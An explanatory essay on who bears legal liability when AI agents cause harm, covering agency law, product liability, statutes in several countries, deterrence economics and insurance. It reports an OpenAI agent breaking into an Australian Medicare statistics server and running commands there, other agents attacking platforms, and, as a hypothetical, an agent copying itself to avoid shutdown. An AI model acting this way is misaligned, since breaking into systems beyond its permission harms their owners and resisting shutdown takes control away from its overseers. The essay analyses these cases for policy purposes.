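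Christina Lee, a law professor at the University of San Diego, objects to any scheme that treats the user as the only principal. As The Regulatory Review explains, she calls developers "shadow principals", a category that doesn't exist in agency law, because they keep influencing an agent in ways its user can't see, such as steering a shopping agent towards shops that share revenue with the developer.

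*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), from the think tank Interface, would divide liability between users and developers by grading agents from Level 1, which do narrow tasks under close supervision, to Level 5, which work on open-ended goals with little human involvement. The grade depends on how general the agent is, whether the user or the system decides when and how it acts, and what outside tools it can reach. Users would bear most of the liability at the lower levels, while developers would bear more at Levels 4 and 5. Developers include both the companies that build the model and those that build the software around it. Interface would often hold them jointly responsible so that a victim need not work out which was at fault.

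Interface itself raises the strongest objection to its proposal. If users are less liable when they have less control, someone might carelessly release a highly autonomous agent, expecting another party to be liable for any damage. Interface therefore wants users to still have a duty to choose and oversee agents carefully. It also concedes that nobody yet has a reliable way to measure an agent's level of autonomy.

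The car cases suggest another problem, that the maker may choose the label. Tesla's driver assistance is Level 2 because Tesla requires the driver to supervise it, and that classification has been the core of its defence even though Autopilot did much of the driving. A developer could likewise call its agent an "assistant" that the user must check, knowing that few users will. Levels would be useful to courts only if they reflected how people use a product.

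### Products and statutes

Herbosch argues that most of this is unnecessary because today's agents resemble ordinary products and the developer is usually in the best position to prevent harm. He would keep negligence and product liability with some adjustments. His boldest adjustment would treat poor training data as a manufacturing defect, making the developer strictly liable without courts having to weigh alternative designs.

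That would help victims, but it fits the category poorly, because every copy of a model carries the effects of the same data. A court would also need to decide how good the data should have been, which is close to asking whether the developer took reasonable care. Herbosch accepts that rapid progress may later require a legal approach that gives more weight to an agent's own behaviour. He wrote this in December 2025, about six months before the Medicare breach described below.

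Under California's AB 316, signed in October 2025, a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" AI can't defend a civil suit on the ground that the AI caused the harm autonomously. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the law does not create strict liability, and that a defendant may still dispute causation and foreseeability and blame other people.

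The software company in the flooded-shop case therefore could not argue to a California jury that the agent, rather than the company, turned off the heat. It could still argue that nobody could have predicted that the agent would treat a silent tenant as absent. Jurors may find the two arguments hard to tell apart. The statute's clearest effect is on how damages are divided. If a jury could assign 40% of the fault to the agent itself, the shopkeeper would lose that share of the damages under several liability, because nobody would pay it.

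The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software put on the market after December 9, 2026, goes further. A victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not carelessness. If a company refuses to hand over relevant evidence, the court must presume that its product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. These presumptions address the Nevada majority's concern in Trejo that the maker controls the information.

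The directive compensates only individuals, for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, and it excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. These limits matter a lot for agents because they would exclude a ruined shop's stock, an unwanted Davos sponsorship or a hacked government server, leaving the victim to rely on national law. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made it easier to prove causation in suits based on fault, but withdrew it in 2025.

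In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products under federal law and let injured people and state attorneys general sue developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings. It appears not to have become law, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027. Senator Mark Warner introduced the narrower AI AGENT Act in 2026. According to The Regulatory Review, it would require consumer agents to work within limited, revocable permissions and keep records of their actions.

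Britain has the most complete model for a machine that acts without supervision, though it covers only vehicles. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without human monitoring. The person in the driving seat is then not criminally responsible for how it drives.

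This avoids the labelling problem because a regulator, not the maker, decides when the human can stop watching. A system like Autopilot would not qualify. The scheme would be hard to copy for AI agents because a car has a registration number and compulsory insurance, whereas an agent has neither and may have thousands of copies running at once. Interface noted in 2025 that self-driving vehicles were not yet in use on British roads, so there was little evidence of how well the acts worked.

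### The Medicare portal

On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from documents tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare statistics server through the public interface, without an account or password. It read parts of internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or deleted anything.

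OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, during a review of billions of runs. On September 10, 83 days after the breach, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email the next day. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on September 24, and Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reported that an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges.

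OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user, so there is no chain of companies to divide the blame among. Under Yao's questions, this was clearly a case of an agent choosing bad means rather than drift, because a human had set a goal, each step served it, and the agent crossed an obvious boundary without asking. Gervais and Nay would stress that the agent tried a second agency after the first kept it out. Both approaches place the blame on OpenAI, as would Interface's levels.

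OpenAI told Information Age that its models had taken "actions we did not intend" (*Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, 2026). That isn't a defense to negligence, which doesn't require intent. If California law applied, AB 316 would also stop OpenAI from blaming the agent's autonomy.

Services Australia would still have trouble recovering money. Product liability doesn't fit an internal agent that OpenAI had not supplied to anyone. A negligence claim would be difficult because most of the agency's loss seems to have been the cost of investigating and repairing the server, and courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses. OpenAI could also argue that the agency's insecure server contributed to the loss. That argument would be stronger if OpenAI was only careless, because courts are reluctant to reduce damages for a victim's carelessness when the wrong was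 deliberate.

The incident is also a hard test for limits on use. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said that OpenAI could have disconnected the computer from the internet. That would have prevented the incident, but an agent researching medical spending needs public statistics. A list of approved websites could easily have included the Medicare portal, since the page the agent misused was open to everyone. OpenAI would have needed to restrict what the agent could send to a site, or have a monitor stop the run when the agent began sending commands to the server.

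Criminal law poses a different problem. Blaine Hattie, an Australian lawyer, told Information Age that agents are "a poor fit" for the offence of unauthorised access to data. An agent can't hold intent or knowledge, so a prosecutor would have to prove them for the person or company behind it. In Amazon v. Perplexity, the Ninth Circuit could treat the shopper as the visitor because the shopper's browser had contacted the store. Here OpenAI was its own agent's user, so only OpenAI could be the visitor, but a court would still have to find that it meant the agent to get in.

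Gervais and Nay suggest recklessness as a way round this, since it requires only that a company knew of a serious risk and ignored it. The evidence of recklessness is weaker for the June breach than it would be for a later one. OpenAI began its review after its agents attacked several platforms in July, and it has since notified dozens of other organisations, so it could hardly claim that a repeat was unforeseeable.

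On November 10, the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident, without publishing the review's findings. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), they include considering mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time and options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Australia already has such an offence for foreign bribery. A company is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this. A similar offence for AI agents would remove the need to prove what anyone at the company intended. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the government also plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties".

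### Dividing a million dollars

To see how much the choice of rule matters, suppose the shop below the frozen apartment sells antique violins and the water does $1 million of damage. The developer's model tends to treat silent people as absent. The software company connected the model to the heating without a confirmation step. The landlord never opened the agent's log. A jury assigns 30% of the fault to the developer, 50% to the software company (the deployer), and 20% to the landlord (the user).

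The table shows who bears the loss after the defendants have settled up among themselves. The last column shows what the shopkeeper loses if the deployer is bankrupt and the other two can pay.

| Rule | Developer | Deployer | Landlord | Shopkeeper | Shopkeeper, if the deployer is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, several liability | $300,000 | $500,000 | $200,000 | $0 | $500,000 |
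| Negligence, joint and several liability | $300,000 | $500,000 | $200,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Product liability, defect only in the deployer's design | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Product liability, defect in the model | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Vicarious liability, agent treated as the landlord's employee | $0 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Yao's contractor rule, several liability | $375,000 | $625,000 | $0 | $0 | $625,000 |
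| Insurer pays first, as in the UK act | $300,000 | $500,000 | $200,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Aiding and abetting | $0 | $0 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| EU directive | $0 | $0 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

The row for Yao's rule leaves out the landlord's share and splits the loss between the two companies in the same ratio as before. Under the insurance scheme, the insurer covers the bankrupt company's $500,000. The shopkeeper gets nothing under the EU directive because violins held for sale are business property, and nothing for aiding and abetting because nobody meant to flood the shop. In practice, the shopkeeper could bring several of these claims at once and collect on the most favourable, but only once for the same loss.

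Strict product liability, though it sounds like the best rule for a victim, leaves the shopkeeper with the whole loss if the only defect is in the bankrupt company's design. In that case, the component rule in Garcia could decide whether a solvent developer has to pay.

How the jury divides fault matters as much as the liability rule. If the jury followed Benavides and put 67% on the landlord because she had clicked through a clear warning, the two companies together would owe only $330,000 under several liability. If she had $300,000 of insurance and no other assets, the shopkeeper would be unable to collect the remaining $370,000, even with both companies solvent. So when a jury assigns more fault to the user, a bystander is likely to collect less, unless the user is a large company.

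Contracts can change every row except the shopkeeper's claims, because the shopkeeper signed nothing. Model suppliers can require their customers to reimburse them for lawsuits. Such a clause would move the developer's $300,000 share to the software company, which would then owe $800,000. If the software company is bankrupt, the clause is worth very little and the developer has to pay its own share.

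## What each rule would reward developers for doing

A developer decides how much to spend on preventing accidents long before a jury divides the loss from one, and what it expects juries to do affects the amount. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out economists' simple model of this choice. A company spends x dollars on care. An accident would do h dollars of harm, and its probability, p(x), falls as x rises. The best level of care for society minimizes the total cost of care and expected harm, x + p(x)h.

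Under strict liability, the company pays h after every accident. Its own expected cost is then also x + p(x)h, so it chooses the best level of care without anyone telling it what that is. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the court requires. If the court requires the best level, the company will meet it, because falling short and paying for accidents would cost more. Both rules lead to the same level of care in the model, but negligence is harder to apply because the court must work out both what the company should have spent and what it did spend.

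The strict-liability result assumes that the company pays for the whole harm. If it expects to pay only a third, it will reject any precaution that prevents less than about $3 of harm for each dollar spent.

### A $5 million safeguard

Suppose a safeguard would cost a developer $5 million and prevent $10 million of expected harm. Suppose also that juries assign 33% of the fault to the developer, as the Miami jury did with Tesla, and the rest to inattentive users. If the developer were strictly liable for only that share, the safeguard would save it $3.3 million in damages. The developer would therefore lose $1.7 million by adding the safeguard and would leave it out, even though Learned Hand's formula favours adding it.

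To compare this with other rules, we need a figure for the harm that the safeguard would not prevent, because a careful company pays for that harm under strict liability but not under negligence. Suppose the agent would do $30 million of expected harm without the safeguard and $20 million with it. The table shows the developer's total expected cost, including the $5 million where it applies.

| Rule | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Does the safeguard pay? |
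|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for 33% | $9.9 million | $11.6 million | No |
| Strict liability for everything | $30 million | $25 million | Yes |
| Strict liability for 33%, plus punitive damages for a fifth of the preventable harm | $13 million | $11.6 million | Yes |
| Negligence, careless developer owes 33% of all the harm | $9.9 million | $5 million | Yes |
| Negligence, careless developer owes 33% of the preventable harm | $3.3 million | $5 million | No |
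| Negligence, careless developer owes all the preventable harm | $10 million | $5 million | Yes |

The punitive damages in the third row follow the ratio in Benavides, $200 million on a loss of $129 million, or $1.55 for each dollar of loss. At that ratio, the safeguard saves the developer money if juries add punitive damages for more than 11% of the preventable harm. That threshold rises to about 17% if the Eleventh Circuit accepts Tesla's reading of the Florida cap, and to about 52% if the court limits punitive damages to the size of Tesla's own share of the loss. Juries are unlikely to award punitive damages often enough to reach 52%, because most companies that skip a worthwhile precaution are not reckless.

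*Punitive Damages* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) argues that deterrence usually justifies punitive awards only if the wrongdoer had a significant chance of escaping liability. If victims trace one loss in four to the company that caused it, damages need to be four times the harm. The Key Largo crash was easy to trace to a Tesla, so on this argument the case for punishing Tesla looks weak. But a maker that always pays a third of the harm has the same weak incentive to prevent harm as one that pays in full a third of the time. Some agents may also be hard to catch. Services Australia learned that OpenAI's agent had broken into its server only because OpenAI told it, 83 days later.

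In the fourth row, negligence gives the developer a reason to add the safeguard even though it bears only a third of the harm, because adding the safeguard frees it from the whole $9.9 million. But the standard has to be clear. If the developer thinks there is an even chance that a jury would excuse it for leaving the safeguard out, its expected cost without the safeguard falls to $4.95 million, just below the safeguard's price.

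The fifth row is closer to the law as formally stated. A plaintiff has to prove that the carelessness caused the loss, so a careless developer should owe nothing for floods that the safeguard would not have stopped. The incentive to be careful then disappears again. Juries probably can't reliably tell which accidents the safeguard would have stopped, and this helps deterrence. If experts learn to rerun an agent with and without a safeguard, verdicts will become more accurate, but a developer with a one-third share will have less reason to be careful.

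In Shavell's model, sharing fault need not weaken a company's incentive to be careful. If everyone else is careful, a careless company is the only one at fault and owes all the damages, so it has reason to be careful too. This holds for a developer and a user who together injure a stranger, as long as the developer expects users to be careful. A developer that knows most users click "approve" without reading can expect to share the blame, so it has less reason to be careful.

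Negligence also does little to limit how widely a company uses a risky product. Suppose a carefully built agent still causes an average of $3 of harm per run and earns its developer $2 per run. Under negligence, the developer owes nothing for that harm and will run the agent as often as it can. Under strict liability, it would stop running the agent or improve it. Shavell says the same problem affects anything courts find hard to include in the standard of care, such as research. A jury can decide that a developer should have added a confirmation step, but it would find it hard to decide that the developer should have spent another year looking for a better way to train the model.

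### What the defendants changed

In the model, companies change their products because they expect to pay damages. But regulators and state attorneys general were also pressuring these companies, and the timing of each change gives some idea of which pressure mattered more.

| Change | Private lawsuits by then | Public authorities by then |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's Autopilot recall, December 2023 | Tesla had won both trials | Federal regulator had been investigating since 2021 |
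| Instagram's Teen Accounts, September 2024 | Many pending, none tried | 45 states and Washington, D.C. had sued Meta |
| Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors, November 2025 | Garcia's suit had survived a motion to dismiss | Federal Trade Commission had demanded information |
| Tesla drops the Autopilot name, early 2026 | $243 million verdict | California had threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars |
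| Meta agrees to time limits for teenagers, August 2026 | $6 million verdict | States' trial was under way |

The clearest case is the recall Tesla filed six weeks after the Lee verdict, when no jury had made it pay anything over Autopilot. Tesla filed it after discussions with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, according to the agency's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). The agency had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part.

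The remedy was a software update, which is far easier to deliver than a repair at a garage. By January 2026 it had reached 98.8% of the 2.03 million cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). It is less clear that the update worked. In April 2024 the agency opened an inquiry into it, citing 20 later crashes. Tesla had met its duty to file a remedy, but NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) notes that owners had to opt in to part of it and could easily reverse it. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reported that, in tests with the driver-facing camera covered, the agency could not find any difference in when the warnings began.

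The name change also looks like a regulator's doing, although it came after the Miami verdict. In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that the name "Autopilot" was misleading. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days, but the department first gave Tesla 60 days to act. Tesla discontinued the Autopilot product in January (Insurance Journal's *Tesla Avoids California Sales Halt Over Autopilot Marketing* (2026)). On February 17, the department announced that Tesla had stopped using the name in its California marketing and would avoid the suspension (California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026)). The verdict may have made keeping the name seem a greater financial risk, but the department's deadline better explains when Tesla dropped it.

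Meta faced several pressures when it introduced Instagram's Teen Accounts, which made teenagers' profiles private by default. Dozens of states were suing the company, and New York was preparing to enforce a new law on addictive feeds (Fortune's *Instagram makes teen accounts private by default* (2024)). Meta says it created the accounts after working with parents and experts. Britain's privacy regulator said the protections followed its own engagement with Instagram (ICO's *Our statement in response to Meta's announcement to introduce teen accounts* (2024)). The Connecticut Attorney General said Teen Accounts did not appear to address the features that made the app addictive.

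The 2026 settlement covers most of what K.G.M.'s lawyers had complained about, according to ABC News' *Meta settlement sparks social media changes for teens* (2026). Teenagers get two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook unless a parent agrees to more. The feeds close from midnight to 6 a.m., and most notifications stop during school hours. Cosmetic surgery filters are removed. Autoplay and personalised recommendations remain unless a teenager or parent turns them off. The settlement is the best evidence that a lawsuit can change a product, but the plaintiffs were states, which could bargain for nationwide terms. A private plaintiff usually asks for money, which the company can pay without changing the product.

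Meta urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same limits, arguing that teenagers who meet a restriction on one app "simply move to another". The argument was self-interested but probably true. Meta also agreed to pay the states more if its rivals adopt the limits, which suggests that it minds restrictions much less when its competitors have them too. A single verdict can't impose the same restrictions on competitors, because it binds only the company that lost.

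Private suits probably had the most influence on Character Technologies. It announced new protections for minors in October 2024, the same week Garcia sued. A year later, facing suits from several more families, it said it would end open-ended chat with its characters for users under 18 by November 25, 2025. In explaining the change, the company mentioned questions from regulators, and the Federal Trade Commission had sent orders for information to it and six other companies that September. But no regulator had ordered the change, and the wrongful-death claims threatened the small company's main product.

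Scholars disagree about how much AI policy should rely on lawsuits. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues for a central role because tort law makes developers pay for the risks they impose on others. He was responding to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see tort law mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives. The table fits their view better than Weil's, but it covers only five changes across four products and can't show features that companies never released because their lawyers advised against them.

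### Records, warnings and approvals

Liability can also reward conduct that makes nobody safer, such as keeping fewer records. Tesla's strikeout log and OpenAI's flagged messages gave plaintiffs evidence against the companies that kept them. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on tracing fault in AI systems, explains that plaintiffs can use internal safety reports to prove what a company knew. A developer might conclude that it would face less legal risk if it didn't test, or didn't write the results down.

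Negligence law partly answers this because it covers what a company should have known as well as what it knew, and it holds experts to an expert's standard. A developer that never tested how its agent handles silent tenants can't plead ignorance if a prudent developer would have tested it. Yao would count missing logs against the company that controlled them and would require tamper-evident records of prompts, tool calls, approvals and permissions. *Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic study of agents that act on other companies' platforms, would make an agent's provider responsible for failing to keep required logs. Logs can also clear a company, as the pedal data may do for Tesla in the Texas crash.

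Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff can't use repairs made after an accident to prove that the product was defective, so a company can fix a fault without the repair counting as an admission. Extending that protection to safety tests would encourage testing, but it would also exclude the best evidence of recklessness. It would probably be better to require testing, so that a company gains nothing by avoiding it.

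Warnings are a more tempting shortcut because they cost little. Suppose a warning prevents no accidents but persuades juries to cut the developer's share of the fault from 33% to 10%. In the example above, that would save the developer $6.9 million under strict liability, whereas the real safeguard would save $3.3 million and cost $5 million.

The car cases suggest that such warnings would do little for safety. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety followed 14 people who were new to partial automation through a month of driving a Tesla. Its *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that they learned to get around the system's limits. The institute also studied three groups of Volvo drivers with different versions of the same system, and linked the technology to more distraction in all three.

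The usual legal reply is that a warning does not excuse a design the maker could reasonably have made safer. The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement takes this position. It is a good one, but it helps less under the consumer-expectation test that the Hsu jury applied.

A human approval step can shift even more blame than a warning because it identifies a person who approved the action. Suppose a building-management agent's memory wrongly records that a tenant has moved out. The agent asks the landlord, "Apartment 4 is vacant. Turn off the heat?", and she approves. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), current law exposes the supervisor who approves the last step, but not the designer of the memory that caused the error. The designer then has little reason to improve the memory. A company could also add approval steps deliberately to shift blame onto the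 person approving, creating what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

Some proposals could make this worse. Yao would let a user's waiver of review increase the user's share of the fault if the waiver was informed, specific and proportionate to the risk. Companies would then have a reason to draft waivers that appear to meet those conditions. *Operational Agency* counts human oversight as one sign that a developer took reasonable care, which could reward developers for having an approval button whether or not anyone uses it properly.

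If the approval log shows that users approve 99.9% of requests in under two seconds, the button is not working as a safeguard, and the developer can see that as easily as Tesla could count strikeouts. Holding users more responsible the better they understand an agent also rewards developers for explaining their agents clearly, as Herbosch (2025) notes in *Liability for AI Agents*. Courts would have to ask what the landlord actually understood, because otherwise developers would respond with long disclosures.

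### Insurance and losses too large to pay

Most companies insure against lawsuits, so their insurers' decisions affect their incentives too. In Shavell's account, insurance doesn't weaken a customer's incentive to be careful if the insurer can see how careful the customer is. The premium then rises and falls with the expected harm, so a safeguard pays for itself by lowering it. If the insurer can't see this, it will usually sell only partial cover, so that the customer still has something to lose. An insurer can easily inspect a sprinkler system, but judging a language model's reliability is difficult even for the company that trained it.

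Some insurers are excluding the risk instead. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard generative AI exclusions, drafted by the policy-form company Verisk, to general liability policies. This may improve a large developer's incentives, because it has to pay for accidents itself, but it can weaken a small deployer's. Suppose a start-up with $3 million in assets sells an agent that has a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 million loss. A $200,000 safeguard would eliminate the expected harm of $1 million a year. But the start-up can't lose more than $3 million, so its expected liability is only $30,000, and it won't buy the safeguard.

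Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Compulsory insurance would help, since an insurer liable for the full $100 million would charge about $1 million a year without the safeguard and almost nothing with it. *Delegation Rights* suggests that providers of high-risk agents might have to hold insurance or post a bond before being certified. Shavell's remedies include vicarious liability for a party with some control over the company that can't pay. In the AI industry, that party would often be the developer, which would then have a reason to check what its customers are building and perhaps to refuse small customers.

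No company or insurer could pay for the largest possible losses. Weil wrote in Noema that if an AI system killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt its maker, which would therefore have no financial reason to care whether the toll was one million or two. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes collecting for such disasters in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the same danger. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* describes the aim as making companies expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

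Suppose a flaw in a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, so the expected harm is $10 million. If the flaw is also expected to cause two accidents that the developer can afford to pay for, a court would add $5 million in punitive damages for each accident.

The proposal extends the four-times-the-harm argument, and it is logical if courts can estimate the probability of a catastrophe, but that would be very hard. If one expert puts the chance at one in a million and another at one in a thousand, the punitive damages for each accident would be $5 million or $5 billion, and juries have no good way to choose between them. The proposal would also strain existing law. In Philip Morris v. Williams (2007), the Supreme Court barred juries from punishing a company for injuries to people outside the lawsuit, and Weil's awards would be for a catastrophe that hasn't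 injured anyone. The Court has let juries consider the harm a defendant's conduct could have caused, but it has not approved awards on this scale.

Another objection is that companies would learn to prevent small accidents, or warning shots, without reducing the large risk. Weil accepted this in a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, but replied that courts should add the most to damages where preventing the small accident also tends to reduce the large risk. An agent that copies itself to an outside server to avoid shutdown would qualify, but one that orders the wrong plumbing parts would not. Weil also conceded, on the Institute for Law & AI's blog, that liability deals poorly with catastrophes that give no warning shots. It also deals poorly with races, in which a leading lab's progress pushes its rivals to hurry, because a court could hardly make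 the leader pay for what the rivals then do.

By February 2026 Weil was combining these ideas in a scheme of strict liability, punitive damages and compulsory insurance that grows with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026). The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 set up a similar scheme for the American nuclear industry, without the punitive damages. Reactor operators must buy private insurance, and after a serious accident all of them pay into a common pool. The act caps their liability at the total of these two layers, which is more than $16 billion. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) uses this precedent to argue for strict but limited liability on developers, with compulsory insurance. Its reasoning is that the operator of an AI system can do less to prevent harm as the model becomes more autonomous and the developer knows more than the operator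 does.

A shared pool gives each company a reason to watch the others, which lawsuits between strangers don't. The drawback is the cap, because victims or taxpayers bear any loss above it. It may also be hard to agree on who belongs in the pool, because anyone can copy and run an open-weight model, whereas the number of nuclear reactors is known.

### Safe harbours and useful products

A safe harbour protects a company from lawsuits if it meets a specified standard. In the model, it is a negligence rule without the uncertainty. Removing the uncertainty helps because, as Shavell notes, when courts make mistakes about care, companies may spend too much on it to avoid being wrongly found negligent. A good safe harbour would turn the doubtful $4.95 million in the example into a clear $9.9 million and get the safeguard built. But the company would have no legal reason to do better than the standard,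 which for AI agents could be out of date within months. Tesla, for example, could follow its industry's guidance without geofencing Autopilot.

The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would give developers immunity from many civil suits if they published certain documents about their models, including the models' known limits. It would apply to developers whose products serve professionals such as doctors and lawyers. This suits users who can judge what they read, but the patient or client harmed by a mistake would not be reading the documents.

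Florida's SB 1616 offered much more protection and asked for much less. Under the Florida Senate's *SB 1616* (2026), the maker of an "advanced driving system", including Level 2 systems, would not have been liable for its design, warnings or performance unless the plaintiff proved one of four things by clear and convincing evidence:

- The harm came directly from a known manufacturing defect in a hardware component.
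- The system broke a federal safety standard for such systems.
- The system was operating outside its operational design domain. This exception did not apply to Level 1 or 2 systems.
- The maker committed fraud or intentionally concealed a known defect that posed an unreasonable risk.

Punitive damages would also have required fraud or concealment, and a maker could have avoided them by showing that its design matched the state of the art.

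Under the bill, Benavides would probably have ended differently. The geofencing claim would have failed because the bill excluded Level 2 systems from the third exception. A fault in the software alone would not count as a hardware defect, so the plaintiffs would have had to try to prove concealment. In the $5 million example, the developer's expected liability would fall to almost nothing, and even a cheap safeguard would cost more than it saved. The fourth exception would also reward developers for not looking for defects, since a maker can't conceal a defect it never looked for. The bill died in the Senate's Judiciary Committee on March 13, according to the Florida Senate's tracker.

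The bill's stated aims were to promote innovation and make liability more predictable, and there is a serious argument for the first. Herbosch points out that a company may have to pay for all the harm its product does while receiving only some of the benefit. Suppose a medical agent prevents $50 million of harm to patients each year, earns its developer $8 million and causes $12 million of harm through its mistakes. Society gains on balance, but under full liability the developer loses $4 million a year and withdraws the agent. If the developer paid for only 33% of the harm, it would make about $4 million a year and keep the agent available.

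So a low share of liability can keep a good product on sale while removing the reason to make it safer. Herbosch proposes keeping strict liability but spreading part of the cost through compulsory insurance or government subsidies. With a $5 million subsidy, the medical agent would make a $1 million profit under full liability, and its developer would still gain from every safeguard that costs less than the harm it prevents. This argument is weaker for most agents now on sale. A shopping agent, for example, mainly benefits the shopper, who can pay for it.

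Vaccines are the best example of liability driving out a useful product. In the 1980s, lawsuits over the vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough led two of its three American makers to leave the market. According to the Supreme Court in Bruesewitz v. Wyeth (2011), the third estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales. Congress responded in 1986 by barring most design-defect suits and creating a fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, that compensates injured people without requiring proof of fault.

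Nothing like that has happened with AI. Tesla still sells Full Self-Driving after the Miami verdict, and Character Technologies restricted one group of customers and stayed in business. The vaccine scheme also depended on a regulator that approves each product before sale, so juries were not the only check on the design. Florida's bill would have removed most of the lawsuits without adding a regulator or a fund.
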